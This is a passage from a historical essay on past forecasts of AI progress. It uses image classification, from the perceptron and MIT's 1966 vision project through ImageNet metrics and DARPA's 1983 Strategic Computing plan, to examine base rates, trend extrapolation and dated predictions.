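# Past forecasts of AI progress and the case of image classification

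## Image classification as a test case for forecasting

Image classification is the task of choosing the right label for a picture from a fixed list. People do this at a glance, but computers did it badly for about half a century. Between 2012 and 2015, computers improved enough to match a trained person on the standard test.

In July 1966, *The Summer Vision Project* (Papert, 1966) outlined a summer's work for a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The final goal was a program that would name objects by matching them with a vocabulary of known ones. A forecaster in 2011 trying to predict when computers would manage this with ordinary photographs could look back on 45 years of mostly slow progress. The best program in that year's main contest still misidentified about one photograph in four, even with five guesses at each. There was little sign that programs would master the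 test within four years.

Progress was slow for decent reasons. Li and Krishna (2022), in *Searching for Computer Vision North Stars*, blame the enormous variety of real objects. A program has to recognise a dog whether it is a poodle or a German shepherd, seen from the front or the side, running or standing still. Many specialists also distrusted the method that eventually worked, the neural network (a program that adjusts a great many numerical weights until its outputs fit its examples). Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, recall that most vision researchers thought a vision system needed careful design by hand and assumed that a neural network would never solve the problem from labelled pictures alone. This is weak evidence of what the whole field believed, because the three built the program that won in 2012 and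 were writing about people who had doubted them.

Image classification is an attractive test case for forecasting because the outcome is known and people made claims about it beforehand. It is less clear whether the case can teach us anything about when a future breakthrough will happen, and that depends a good deal on what exactly one thinks happened.

### The task and the test

Given a photograph of a taxi at the kerb, a classification program returns the word "taxi". A detection program has to draw a labelled box around every taxi in the picture and around every other object on its list. Scene understanding is a broader and vaguer task. The program would have to work out that the woman with the suitcase wants the cab and that somebody else is already in it. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) uses "object recognition" for classification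 and detection together, so "computers can now recognise objects" may refer to either achievement, and the two may have different dates.

The standard test was the ImageNet challenge, a yearly contest from 2010 to 2017 in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. It is a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. Competitors trained their programs on about 1.2 million labelled photographs and then ran them on new ones. The organisers kept the correct answers for the new photographs hidden, and later published them only for the 2010 contest.

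Each test photograph had only one official label. As Russakovsky and colleagues explain, a picture labelled "strawberry" might also contain an apple, and a program cannot determine which of the two the annotators chose. The organisers therefore allowed five guesses per photograph. The top-5 error is the share of photographs for which none of the five guesses matches the official label.

The University of Tokyo's *ILSVRC2010 annotation results #8001-#9000* lists its program's guesses for a photograph of a taxi, in order, as amphibious vehicle, go-kart, Model T, taxi and racing car. The picture counts as a success under top-5 error because the correct label is among the five guesses, but it would count as a failure under top-1 error, which considers only the first. For a photograph of a mop, the program guessed mosquito, boot, cornet, padlock and flute, which is a failure under both measures.

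The first ten photographs on the Tokyo list illustrate how top-5 and top-1 error are calculated. The program's five guesses include the right label for eight of the photographs but not for a blackberry and an oxcart, so its top-5 error is 20 percent. Its top-1 error is 30 percent, because the correct label for a ground beetle was only its third guess. Ten pictures are far too few to judge a program. Russakovsky and colleagues report a top-5 error of 44.6 percent for the same laboratory's official 2010 entry. Five labels drawn at random from the 1,000 would miss 99.5 percent of the time.

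The organisers also tried top-1 error and a third measure, which penalised confusing two breeds of dog less than confusing a dog with a container ship. All three measures ranked the competitors in the same order, so from 2012 the organisers kept only top-5. That was enough to pick a winner, but the measures may still have differed on how far ahead the winner was.

### Kahneman's curriculum team

Much of the vocabulary for forecasting from past cases comes from a school textbook project that went badly. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Kahneman, a psychologist, describes assembling a team in the 1970s to write a curriculum on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year of Friday meetings, the team had a detailed outline, a couple of chapters and a few trial lessons. Kahneman then asked everyone to write down privately how long it would take to submit a finished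 draft. The estimates clustered around two years, ranging from one and a half to two and a half.

He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, how other teams that had built a curriculum from scratch had fared from this stage on. Fox's own estimate had been as optimistic as everyone else's, but he now said that about 40 percent of those teams had never finished. All the teams he could recall finishing had taken between seven and ten years. When asked how the present team compared in skills and resources, he rated it slightly below average.

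The team talked this over for a few minutes and carried on as before. The book was ready eight years later. By then the ministry had lost its enthusiasm, and nobody used it.

Fox's other teams are a reference class, the set of past cases with which a forecaster compares a new one. The 40 percent rate of failure to finish is a base rate, meaning how often an outcome occurred in the reference class. Forecasting from the record of similar cases is called taking the outside view. The team instead took the inside view by forecasting from details of its own case, such as its outline and two chapters. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid choices and bold forecasts*, attribute overly optimistic forecasts to the inside view, because it anchors predictions on plans and scenarios.

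Kahneman advises starting from the base rate and then adjusting for the details. If all you know about a woman is that she lives in New York City, your best guess at her height is the average for women there. If you then learn that her son is the starting center of his high school basketball team, you guess higher. Fox's judgment that the team was "below average" called for a similar adjustment, to a forecast slightly worse than the other teams' record.

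The story doesn't prove much, as Kahneman acknowledges when he calls the accuracy of the outside view in this instance "surely a fluke". Fox was working from memory, and Kahneman does not say how many teams Fox had in mind. But the argument doesn't depend on the outside view matching the eight years exactly. The team's most cautious member expected two and a half years, and the fastest team Fox could remember had taken seven, so there would still be a gap even if Fox's memory was off by quite a lot.

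People have since used both terms more broadly. The EA Forum's encyclopedia-style entry *Inside vs. outside view* lists several related senses and notes that Daniel Kokotajlo proposed in 2021 replacing the terms with less ambiguous ones. Kahneman's original sense is narrower and easier to check, because anyone who claims to take the outside view in that sense must be able to list the cases.

That list is hard to write for image classification in 2011. Fox had an obvious set of teams to consider, but the cases most like a machine that names photographs might be other unsolved problems in AI, other contests with a published score, or new technologies in general, and these could easily give different answers. The 45 years of vision research don't settle the matter either, because they are a single case that was still unfinished in 2011. Kahneman's team was too optimistic, which the record of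 other teams would have corrected, whereas an observer of computer vision in 2011 had seen a discouraging record and risked being too pessimistic.

### Trend lines and jumps

Extrapolation means extending a measured trend beyond the last data point. Kahneman's team did this roughly, using the number of chapters the book needed and the time the first two had taken, and perhaps adding a few months for safety. The estimate was wrong because the early chapters were easier than the rest and the team was probably at its most committed when writing them. Later, divorces, illnesses and trouble with bureaucracies led to long stretches in which the team wrote hardly anything.

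An observer in 2011 could also have extrapolated from the ImageNet scores. Russakovsky and colleagues give the best top-5 error as 28.2 percent in 2010 and 25.8 percent in 2011. Li and Krishna put human error on these photographs at about 5 percent, which a straight line through the two scores reaches around 2020. A line through only two points is not very reliable, and these two come from slightly different tests. The organisers changed 321 of the 1,000 categories between the 2010 and 2011 contests, partly to remove ones like "New Zealand beach", which have no clear edges for a program to draw a box around.

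Sometimes a new result lands far above the trend line. A discontinuity is a jump of this kind, and its size is the number of years of progress at the old rate that it equals. The definition comes from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course of AI, and AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) includes a worked example. Suppose that some measure of performance stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. Now a new machine reaches 800. The gain of 200 units is what the old rate would have delivered in 100 years. Five years have actually passed, so the machine has arrived 95 years early. In general:

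size of jump in years = (new value − last value) ÷ old yearly rate − years since the last value

AI Impacts calls a jump worth 10 to 100 years of earlier progress moderate, and one worth 100 years or more large. For comparison, its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine as capable as a person in every area) describes a 2007 jump in computer chess worth a bit over five years.

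The formula's main weakness is its reliance on the old yearly rate. If the earlier trend in the worked example had been four units a year instead of two, the same machine would be only 45 years early. Someone also has to decide which past period counts as the trend, and whether it was a straight line or a curve. AI Impacts acknowledges that it makes these decisions by judgment.

### Three questions for the history

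The history of image classification bears on three questions: how long hard problems take to solve, whether the solution comes suddenly, and whether anyone could have predicted this beforehand. Answering them requires choosing a start date, an end date and a measure of progress, and these choices can change the answers considerably.

The age of the problem depends on the starting point. In 2011, it was 45 years old counting from Papert's memo, or one year old counting from the first ImageNet contest. The longer count applies to the goal of making a computer name what is in a picture, and the shorter one to a particular test with a particular score. A claim that the problem is solved also has to state the measure used. A program that matches people on ImageNet has matched them on 1,000 categories of web photographs, and Li and Krishna point out that nobody can use ImageNet to train a computer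 to detect tumours, because it contains no such pictures.

A forecaster comparing durations across many problems also has to decide how to treat the ones with no end date, such as Fox's 40 percent. If you include only solved problems, you leave out those that people abandoned or are still stuck on, and your average comes out too short.

Whether progress looks sudden depends even more on accurate records, because the size of a jump is measured against the earlier rate of progress, and calculating that rate requires dated scores from before the jump. Those scores can be misdated even for a contest with public records. Li helped create ImageNet, but Li and Krishna write at one point that the error rate was 33.6 percent when the competition began in 2009. Elsewhere in the same essay they date the first contest to 2010, which agrees with Russakovsky and colleagues, whose table lists error rates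 of 28.2 percent for the 2010 winner and 33.6 percent for the runner-up. Anyone who took 33.6 percent in 2009 as the starting point would calculate a fall of 3.9 percentage points a year up to 2011, and a straight line at that rate would reach human level in 2016 instead of 2020.

The choice of measure can mislead just as much. Cutting a program's error rate from 20 percent to 10 sounds like a revolution when described as halving its mistakes, but like steady progress when described as raising its accuracy from 80 percent to 90. Whether it counts as a jump depends on how earlier scores had been moving on the chosen scale, and it is best to choose the scale before looking at the result.

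Predictions recorded in advance are the best evidence of whether anyone could have foreseen the progress in image classification. For each one, the start date is the day the forecaster made the prediction, the end date is the day by which it was supposed to come true, and the measure is the result that would have confirmed it. Krizhevsky and his colleagues may well be right about what most vision researchers assumed, but a statement from before the 2012 contest would be better evidence than their recollection from 2017.

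Hindsight can also distort how historians judge old forecasts. Muehlhauser (2016), in a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, examined early predictions about AI to see whether present-day forecasts should be corrected for past mistakes. He had encountered the view that the field has a history of hype, and that current projections are therefore probably too optimistic as well. He found many of the original statements, read them in context, and tried to imagine what he would have thought of them at the time. He guessed that Hubert Dreyfus, the main critic of the early years, would have persuaded him, but said he couldn't be confident.

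The same standard must apply to sceptics. A prediction in 2011 that no program would reach 5 percent top-5 error on ImageNet before 2020 could be proved wrong. It would be unfair to later count a remark that computer vision still had a long way to go as either right or wrong, because no result could have refuted it.

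## First promises and first vision programs, 1957–1973

In July 1958, American newspapers reported that the US Navy was paying for a machine that would learn to see. The machine was the perceptron, an early neural network designed by Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo. A small part of what the newspapers promised had a date attached, so readers can now check whether it came true.

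### The perceptron

*The Perceptron* (Rosenblatt, 1958) describes a machine with three kinds of unit. Sensory points form an artificial retina, and each point is on or off depending on the light that falls on it. Wires connect these points, largely at random, to association units, and each wire either excites or inhibits the unit it reaches. An association unit adds up its inputs and fires if the total reaches a fixed threshold. Its signal goes to the response units, which produce an answer such as "square" or "circle".

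Learning changes only how much each association unit's signal counts, now called its weight. In the 1958 design, the experimenter showed the machine a square and forced it to respond "square", and the units active at that moment gained strength. Another square in roughly the same place would set off many of the same units, and their stronger signals would favour the same answer.

Textbooks now teach a slightly later rule, which corrects the weights only after a mistake. Let x be 1 for an association unit that fires and 0 for one that doesn't, w its weight, and θ the threshold of the response unit. The machine answers "square" if

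w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ θ

and "circle" otherwise. If it wrongly answers "circle", it adds 1 to the weight of every unit that fired. If it wrongly answers "square", it subtracts 1 from each of them.

Suppose there are three association units, A, B and C, all with weight 0, and the machine outputs "square" when the total reaches the threshold of 1. A square activates A and B, while a circle activates B and C. The first image is a square, which gives a total of 0, so the machine wrongly outputs "circle" and the weights of A and B rise to 1. The next image is a circle, which gives a total of 1, so the machine wrongly outputs "square". The weight of B then drops to 0 and that of C to −1. After that, the square gives a total of 1 and the circle a total of −1, so the machine classifies both correctly.

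Recognizing a square in a new position is harder than recognizing one from the training set. Rosenblatt (1958), writing in his laboratory's magazine *Research Trends*, calculated that a perceptron with 100 association units for each answer, trained on 100 squares and 100 circles, would be right 92 percent of the time on figures from its training and 85 percent of the time on new ones. With more units, both numbers would approach 100 percent. He derived these figures from theory, but reported that simulations on an IBM 704 computer had confirmed the main predictions.

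### What the newspapers promised

The Office of Naval Research presented the perceptron to reporters in Washington on 7 July with a modest demonstration. According to Visionary Marketing (2024), a marketing blog that reproduces the press story, the IBM 704 learned after 50 attempts to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right.

The next day's *New York Times* went much further. *The machine that learned too early* (2026), a blog history of the perceptron, quotes the newspaper's description of an embryonic computer that the Navy expected to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". The newspaper also predicted that later perceptrons would recognise people and call out their names. The only promise with a date, which Visionary Marketing also reproduces, was that a first perceptron able to read and write would be ready in about a year, at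 a cost of $100,000.

Rosenblatt shares the blame for these claims with reporters. Popular Science's *From the archives* attributes to him the claim that people could build conscious brains that reproduced themselves on an assembly line. His own magazine article opens by announcing that a machine able to identify its surroundings without human training would soon exist, and promises a working model within the next year. The article closes with a warning, absent from the headline, that readers should not expect practical applications soon and that the next stage might take "two years or ten years".

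The machine he built, the Mark I Perceptron, had a 20-by-20 grid of light sensors and 512 potentiometers (adjustable electrical resistors). It could learn to sort simple patterns, which was far short of reading and writing. In *Undercover Algorithm*, O'Connor (2022) used declassified files to show that it was also tried on a real problem. The National Photographic Interpretation Center, the American agency that examined spy-plane and satellite film, had far more pictures than its staff could look at. From 1963 to 1966 the agency explored whether the perceptron could help, and then left it out of its next research contract.

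By June 1963 the agency's staff had identified the main difficulty, which was that someone had to bring each image to a standard scale and orientation before the machine could use it. Rosenblatt had described this problem in 1958, when he pointed out that squares of a fixed size in a fixed position would be easy to recognise by comparing them with stored images. His machine was supposed to make such preparation unnecessary. But his simplest design measured the similarity of two shapes by how much they overlapped on the retina, so an aircraft at the edge of a photograph registered as having little similarity to the same aircraft in the middle.

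O'Connor also blames slow processors, too little storage and the handful of images available for training, and thinks some of what was missing took 40 to 50 years to arrive. The perceptron was an ancestor of the method that eventually worked, but anyone who expected it to succeed soon after 1958 was wrong by decades.

Interest in perceptrons collapsed after 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published a book on their mathematical limits. For example, no choice of weights lets a perceptron answer "yes" only when exactly one of two units fires. Each unit's weight must reach the threshold by itself, and the threshold must be above zero so that the machine answers "no" when neither fires. The two weights together then exceed the threshold, so the machine wrongly answers "yes" when both fire. A network with a further layer can solve this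 problem.

According to a standard textbook that Muehlhauser cites, funding for neural networks then dwindled to almost nothing. Olazaran, a sociologist who studied the controversy, disputes that the mathematics alone settled the matter. He attributes the verdict that researchers had to abandon neural networks to the rise of symbolic AI, a rival approach in which programmers write descriptions and rules for the computer to apply. Symbolic AI also dominated the first attempts to make computers see solid objects.

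### Roberts and the world of blocks

In an MIT doctoral thesis, *Machine perception of three-dimensional solids*, Roberts (1963) described programs that worked out which solid objects were in a photograph of blocks. The first reduced the photograph to a line drawing of the edges. The second interpreted the drawing using models of a cube, a wedge and a six-sided prism. It could stretch, turn and move each model, and join several into a more complicated object. It searched for a combination that would have produced the lines in the drawing.

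A single photograph doesn't normally show how far away an object is, because a small cube nearby can look like a large one in the distance. Roberts dealt with this ambiguity by giving the program facts about the camera and about how objects rest on one another. If a block must stand on a surface and the camera's position is known, only one size and distance fit the photograph. The program could then calculate the position of every object in the scene, including those partly hidden behind others.

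This impressive result came three years before the Summer Vision Project. But it depended on every object being a combination of the three models, and on the first program producing a nearly complete drawing, which Roberts's simple line-following method often couldn't do. Falk (1970) was still working on this problem at Stanford seven years later. The main advance in *Computer Interpretation of Imperfect Line Data as a Three-Dimensional Scene* was a program that could handle flawed drawings, again using known models.

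### The Summer Vision Project

In his memo on MIT's vision project for the summer of 1966, Papert assigned separate parts of the work to eleven people and made one of them, Gerald Sussman, the coordinator. The aim was to build "a significant part of a visual system". This plan was more sensible than the story computer scientists like to tell, in which a professor told a student to solve vision over the summer. Leslie Lamport, one of the eleven, later wrote in a note on *Summer Vision Programs* that he had spent that summer programming for the project. He did not remember the document, which described his programs, and thought it had no technical interest.

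The memo sets three goals. The first is to divide a picture into likely objects, likely background and "chaos". The second is to describe the shape and surface of each region. The third is to name the objects. Papert sketches how this would work for a cylinder. The program could call a region a cylinder if it found one smooth, convex face next to another face bounded by two parallel straight lines and two parallel curves.

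The group planned to analyse scenes of balls, bricks and cylinders that didn't overlap by some point in July. The objects would have evenly coloured or textured faces, and the background would be plain. At the start of August, the group would move on to more complicated surfaces and backgrounds. Papert's examples are a cigarette pack with writing on it and a cylindrical battery. After that would come "tools, cups, etc."

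Papert expected to get from plain bricks to cups in about two months, though nobody promised to solve vision by September. A cup is much harder to describe than a cylinder because cups come in many shapes and may have a handle, which may be out of sight.

The laboratory's later reports make it possible to check the timetable. *1968–1969 Progress Report* (Minsky and Papert, 1969) covers work up to February 1970, about three and a half years after the memo. By then the laboratory had a complete chain of programs leading from a camera picture to named objects. The report's examples of objects the chain could recognise are wedges, pyramids and rectangular blocks, and it could learn to identify arrangements of them such as rows, towers and bridges. Others in the group were studying spheres and a bowl of fruit, but Minsky and Papert do not claim to have a working program for cups or tools. In the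 same year the laboratory demonstrated a robot that looked at a structure of blocks and built a copy, which Lazebnik's lecture history *Computer vision* lists among the landmarks of the period.

That puts the group close to its July target after more than three years, but still unable to meet its August one. A Stanford group also had trouble with curved objects. It reported in the early 1970s that its first attempts at cones, cylinders and spheres hadn't gone far enough to show whether existing techniques would work on them.

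### Why blocks did not lead to photographs

Minsky and Papert called most past attempts to analyse scenes by computer "rather fruitless" and tried to explain why. Nearly all of those programs cleaned up the picture, sharpened its features, extracted edges and corners, grouped these into objects, and identified the objects, in that fixed order. Each stage passed its mistakes on to the next. If each of the five stages were right 90 percent of the time and any mistake made the final answer wrong, that answer would be right only 59 percent of the time.

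An early stage often lacks the information it needs, so making each stage more accurate wasn't enough. Minsky and Papert describe measurements of a very simple scene, three dull white cubes under a lamp against a dark background. Brightness changed at real edges, but also at a highlight, a crack between two cubes, the reflection of one cube in another, two shadow boundaries and a spot of dirt. A program that uses only a few points can't distinguish the edge of an object from the rest. It needs information about the whole scene and the lighting, and perhaps about what the object is, even though identifying the object is its task.

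They proposed to solve this by using knowledge about objects to guide the search for edges. If a program has found most of a block, it can predict where the missing lines should be and check those places. This leaves tens of possible lines to test instead of thousands. Manuel Blum, a member of the group, showed that when a structure consists entirely of rectangular blocks, a program can reconstruct many of its inner edges from the outline alone.

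This worked well for blocks because blocks are regular. Their edges are straight, opposite edges are parallel and corners come in a few types, so a program that has found part of a block can infer much of the rest. The outline of a dog, cup, mushroom or container ship gives much weaker clues about what is inside it. Progress in recognising blocks therefore gave forecasters little evidence about when computers would recognise ordinary objects, even though both tasks were called vision.

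The successes could easily mislead people. Minsky and Papert (1972), in *Artificial Intelligence Progress Report*, recall a 1964 program that solved the picture analogies found in intelligence tests about as well as fifteen-year-olds. The program could handle only that one kind of puzzle, with simple geometric figures, and it didn't improve with practice. But a person who can solve such puzzles can also recognise a cup, so it was natural to expect something similar from a machine, and an observer might have wrongly concluded that computers were approaching teenage ability in visual thinking. By 1972 the "blocks world" was one of their laboratory's two main settings for experiments, along with children's stories.

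### Predictions with dates

Most of the famous predictions of the period were about intelligence in general rather than vision. Muehlhauser found the original wording of several. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, made his chess prediction in a 1957 talk, which he published with Allen Newell the following year. I. J. Good was a British mathematician and wartime codebreaker.

| Forecaster and year | Prediction | Due | Outcome |
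|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957 | A computer will be world chess champion within ten years | 1967 | A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997 |
| Good, 1959 | A really useful artificial brain in 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½ | 1972–1989 | Missed |
| Simon, 1960 | Machines will be capable of any work a man can do within 20 years | 1980 | Missed |
| Good, 1962 | Machines will set off an explosive development in science | 1978 | Missed |
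| Minsky, 1967 | The problem of creating artificial intelligence will be "substantially solved" within a generation | 1990s, if a generation is 25 to 30 years | Missed |
| Good, 1970 | A machine far surpassing any human intellect, around 1994, give or take ten years | 1984–2004 | Missed |

Good deserves some credit for giving ranges, although they were too narrow. Between 1962 and 1970, he moved his estimate for roughly the same event from 1978 to 1994, so the predicted wait grew from 16 years to 24.

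People often cite Simon's prediction about work from a 1965 book, but Muehlhauser dates it to 1960. He also doubts that Simon meant machines with fully human abilities, because Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in some jobs. This defence is limited, because people could keep that advantage even if machines were able to do every job. Simon's claim about what machines would be able to do was wrong. His list of the jobs people would keep was more accurate, since it included manual work and the control of machinery in rough, unpredictable surroundings, both of which require good eyesight.

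The best-known prediction probably shouldn't count. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it. Muehlhauser points out that the same article calls Alan Turing "Ronald" and describes a robot as fit to roam the moon for months, when it could barely travel down a straight corridor. Including this quotation makes the early optimists look worse than the evidence warrants.

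Minsky made a claim closer to vision at a panel discussion in 1961. He said he would bet that the IBM 704, properly programmed, could read printed letters faster than a person. He gave no date, and John Pierce, who ran research at Bell Labs, asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live to see it.

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method to make expert forecasting more systematic. Organisers question experts separately, show them a summary of the group's answers and then ask again. RAND's best-known early Delphi study, by Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer, came out in 1964. The method keeps a famous or forceful panellist from dominating, but it can't correct a mistake that most of the panel shares. Research showing how poorly experts forecast came later, and Muehlhauser thinks he would have trusted expert forecasts more had he lived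 at the time, without that research.

A survey that Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, published in 1973 gives a better picture of opinion in the field. He reported when 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence expected computers to have the intelligence of an adult human. According to Muehlhauser, 27 percent chose 20 years or less, 32 percent chose 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent chose more than 50 years (the total is 101 because of rounding). The survey dates from 1972, so the 27 percent who chose 20 years or less had been proved wrong by 1992.

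If the middle group's answers were spread evenly over its 30 years, the median respondent expected success after about 42 years, or around 2014. That is far more cautious than Simon's or Minsky's forecasts. Part of the gap may come from timing, because the field had had several disappointments by 1972. Nobody ran a comparable survey in 1960. But most early publications on AI contained no forecast, so the famous quotations come from people who were unusually willing to make one.

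### The sceptics

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, made the most accurate forecasts that bear on vision. In remarks from 1961 that Muehlhauser reprints, Shannon listed pattern recognition among the tasks that were unusually difficult for computers. He suspected that it needed a different type of machine, in which the work was spread over many components and no single component had an easily described job. Modern neural networks fit this description fairly well. In 1963 he added that research on imitating nerve cells had a long-range future, but that he didn't expect spectacular results within a decade or two unless there was a breakthrough in neurophysiology.

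Shannon was right about the timing, since by the end of 1983 computers still could not name what was in ordinary photographs. He was less accurate about the hardware, because the neural network that won the ImageNet challenge in 2012 ran on digital computers, which imitated the distributed design in software.

Some sceptics also reasoned badly. Mortimer Taube, a librarian, argued in 1961 that a theorem in mathematical logic ruled out machine intelligence. Muehlhauser objects that human brains are intelligent despite the theorem, so it is unclear why machines couldn't be. Taube also seemed to argue that machines couldn't learn, even though he admitted that some programs already learned to play games.

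The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a much stronger case in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 paper for RAND. He argued that people rely on a sense of the whole situation and of what matters in it, and that programmers couldn't reduce this to explicit rules. Muehlhauser judges that Dreyfus's criticisms of 1960s methods were largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. Researchers at the MIT laboratory ran into a similar problem when they found that a program couldn't identify an edge without knowing about the scene.

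Dreyfus was careless about the scope of his argument. He often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant one programmed with explicit rules. He gave good reasons for that narrower claim, and it held up well for recognising objects, because hand-written rules never succeeded at it. But a reader in 1965 who took him literally would have concluded that computers would never recognise photographs, which proved false in 2012.

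James Lighthill, a mathematician, reviewed the field for the British government in 1973. One of his main objections was that methods that worked on small problems failed on larger ones, because the number of possibilities grows too quickly. If each line in a drawing could belong to either of two objects, there are about a million combinations for 20 lines and about a trillion for 40. This was a sound criticism of programs that searched through possibilities, and the experience with blocks supported it.

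Lighthill's report gave the British government grounds to end support for AI research at all but two universities. That decision depended on what programs couldn't do in 1973 and on the assumption that further research was unlikely to succeed. Lighthill had much better evidence about existing programs than about methods that nobody had yet made work.

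## Hand-written models, national plans and digit readers, 1974–1999

From the mid-1970s to the late 1990s, most researchers who wanted a computer to recognise an object wrote down what the object looked like and had a program search for it. In the 1980s governments paid for this work on a large scale and set dates for the results. A much smaller group built networks that learned shapes from examples. By 1999 these networks could read handwritten digits, but no program of either kind could reliably name what was in an ordinary photograph.

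### Marr's three stages

David Marr, a British neuroscientist at MIT, gave the best-known account of how a machine might see. His book *Vision*, published in 1982, two years after his death, treated seeing as a calculation in three stages.

In the first stage, the program blurs the picture slightly to remove specks and finds the places where brightness changes most sharply. It joins these into edges, bars and blobs, which Marr called the primal sketch. In the second stage, it works out the distance of each visible patch of surface and the direction it faces. It can use shading, texture, motion or the small differences between two cameras' views. Marr called the result the 2½-D sketch because it covers only the visible surfaces. In the third stage, the program builds a solid model of the object and looks for it in a catalogue of known shapes. At the coarsest level, the model of a person is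 one upright cylinder. Finer levels have separate cylinders for the head, trunk and limbs, and then for the parts of each arm, down to the fingers.

Marr intended the third stage to overcome the perceptron's difficulty with shapes in new positions. He described an object relative to its own axis, so the description would be the same from any viewpoint. But the program first has to find the axis using the output of the two earlier stages, so their mistakes carry over into the description.

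Work on the early stages, such as edge detection, has held up better than work on the last stage, object recognition. Lazebnik's lecture history *Computer vision* includes a 1986 paper on edge detection among her ten favourite "classical" papers, but lists 1980s attempts to recognise objects by aligning geometric models with pictures under "dead ends".

### ACRONYM and the airliner

Around 1980, Rodney Brooks, then at Stanford, built ACRONYM, one of the most complete model-matching programs. He tried it on aerial photographs of airports.

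The user described each object as a set of generalised cones. A generalised cone is the solid that a flat shape sweeps out as it moves along a line, possibly changing size. For example, a circle moving along a straight line gives a fuselage. The user could give measurements as ranges, so one model could cover a family of aircraft. ACRONYM then predicted how the cones would look from above, mostly as long strips, and searched the photograph for strips that matched.

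If each pixel covers between 50 and 60 centimetres of ground and the program finds a strip 125 pixels long, the strip is between 62 and 75 metres long. The program can rule out a Lockheed L-1011 airliner, which is about 54 metres long, but not a Boeing 747, which is about 71 metres long. If the aircraft is a 747, each pixel must cover about 57 centimetres, and the wings, which span about 60 metres, should measure about 105 pixels from tip to tip, which the program can check. Each successful match narrows the possibilities for the next, so a few good strips can be enough to identify the aircraft.

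Airliners suit this method unusually well because they are rigid, come in a few designs with known measurements, and stand on open concrete at airports.

### Why a chair is harder

In *Strategic Computing*, a history of an American military research programme, Roland and Shiman (2002) use the example of a chair to explain model matching. A computer that stores the characteristics of a chair should be able to recognise one.

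A first attempt at those characteristics might be a flat seat about 45 centimetres from the floor, four legs and an upright back. This fits a kitchen chair but excludes an office chair on a single column, a rocking chair and a beanbag. If the programmer loosens the model by making the legs and back optional, a coffee table qualifies too. The programmer can instead write a separate model for each type of chair, but every extra model adds another way to match the wrong object.

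A program with a perfect description of a kitchen chair would still often fail to recognize one in a photograph. The chair may be pushed under a table, hiding the seat, with a coat hung over the back. Its legs may be dark against a dark floor, so the program finds no edges there, while their shadows on the far wall have long, straight, sharp edges. The program has to decide which strips in the image belong to the chair before it has reliable evidence that there is a chair.

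Lighthill's objection about the number of combinations also applies here. With six parts to place and 100 strips in the picture, there are about 860 billion ways to assign a different strip to each part. Rules about size and position eliminate nearly all of these, but any rule can also make the program miss a real chair. A faster computer would shorten the search, but the programmer would still have to work out which rules to write.

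These failures were easy to underestimate because each had an obvious fix, such as adding a rule for coats or shadows. An observer who watched programmers add these rules might reasonably have expected the failures to run out eventually.

### The Strategic Computing Initiative

In October 1983 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, published a plan for a new generation of intelligent machines. The agency expected to spend about $600 million in the first five years. *Computer technology*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book in Issues in Science and Technology, describes the programme as a ten-year, billion-dollar initiative.

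The main test for vision in DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) was a driverless army vehicle. DARPA imagined a scout that could cross up to 50 kilometres of open country, at speeds of up to 60 kilometres an hour, and identify targets when it arrived. The plan sets milestones for the vision system at two-year intervals.

| US fiscal year | Target for machine vision |
|---|---|
| 1986 | Model simple terrain and recognise crude objects in it |
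| 1988 | Recognise landmarks in simple terrain and match them with a map |
| 1990 | Do the same for landmarks and obstacles in complex terrain, using rich descriptions of objects |
| 1992 | Carry out reconnaissance in a changing environment |

DARPA knew that its computers were too slow. An experimental robot at one university needed 15 minutes of computing for each metre it moved along a corridor. Doing the same calculation at 60 kilometres an hour would require a computer 15,000 times faster. In one section of the plan, DARPA estimated that the vehicle would need 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, and in a later section, a trillion operations a second. The most powerful conventional computers at the time managed 30 to 40 million instructions a second. DARPA expected parallel machines, with many processors working at once, to close the gap. It expected the software to improve mainly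 through better models of objects and more stored knowledge about them.

The dates were more ambitious than the specialists wanted. According to Roland and Shiman, the manager responsible, Clinton Kelly, polled experienced vision researchers on what they could achieve by when. He found their answers far too cautious, and later recalled that he "sort of added twenty percent to them". The researchers objected, and the two sides settled on a schedule that Kelly thought too easy and the researchers still thought too hard. The milestones therefore overstate how optimistic vision researchers were in 1983. The researchers' own forecasts could also be too optimistic, though. DARPA's earlier programme on image understanding began in the 1970s as a five-year effort and was still running after twenty years.

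The vehicle, which the aerospace company Martin Marietta built and ran near Denver, met the standard set for its first road test in May 1985. It covered 1,016 metres of road in 1,060 seconds, or about 3.5 kilometres an hour. It steered by its camera for 870 of those metres, and the rules allowed it to drive without the camera for up to a quarter of the way. In November it passed a harder test, with speeds of up to 10 kilometres an hour on straight stretches and steering by camera throughout.

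Following a road was much harder than Kelly or the engineers had expected. The vision system's performance varied from day to day with the light. Dirt on the tarmac caused errors, and in autumn so did low sun reflecting off polished pebbles. A road-finding program from the University of Maryland that had worked in the laboratory sometimes calculated that the road folded back under itself. Its replacement assumed that the ground was flat, and the next one could handle hills but not curves. At Carnegie Mellon University, which had its own test vehicle, a similar system mistook tree trunks for roads.

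The road tests hindered the research because Martin's engineers had so many public demonstrations to prepare for that they worked on whatever the next one required, and university groups had little chance to try their programs on the vehicle. Contracts for the underlying vision research also came late, some almost two years after the announcement.

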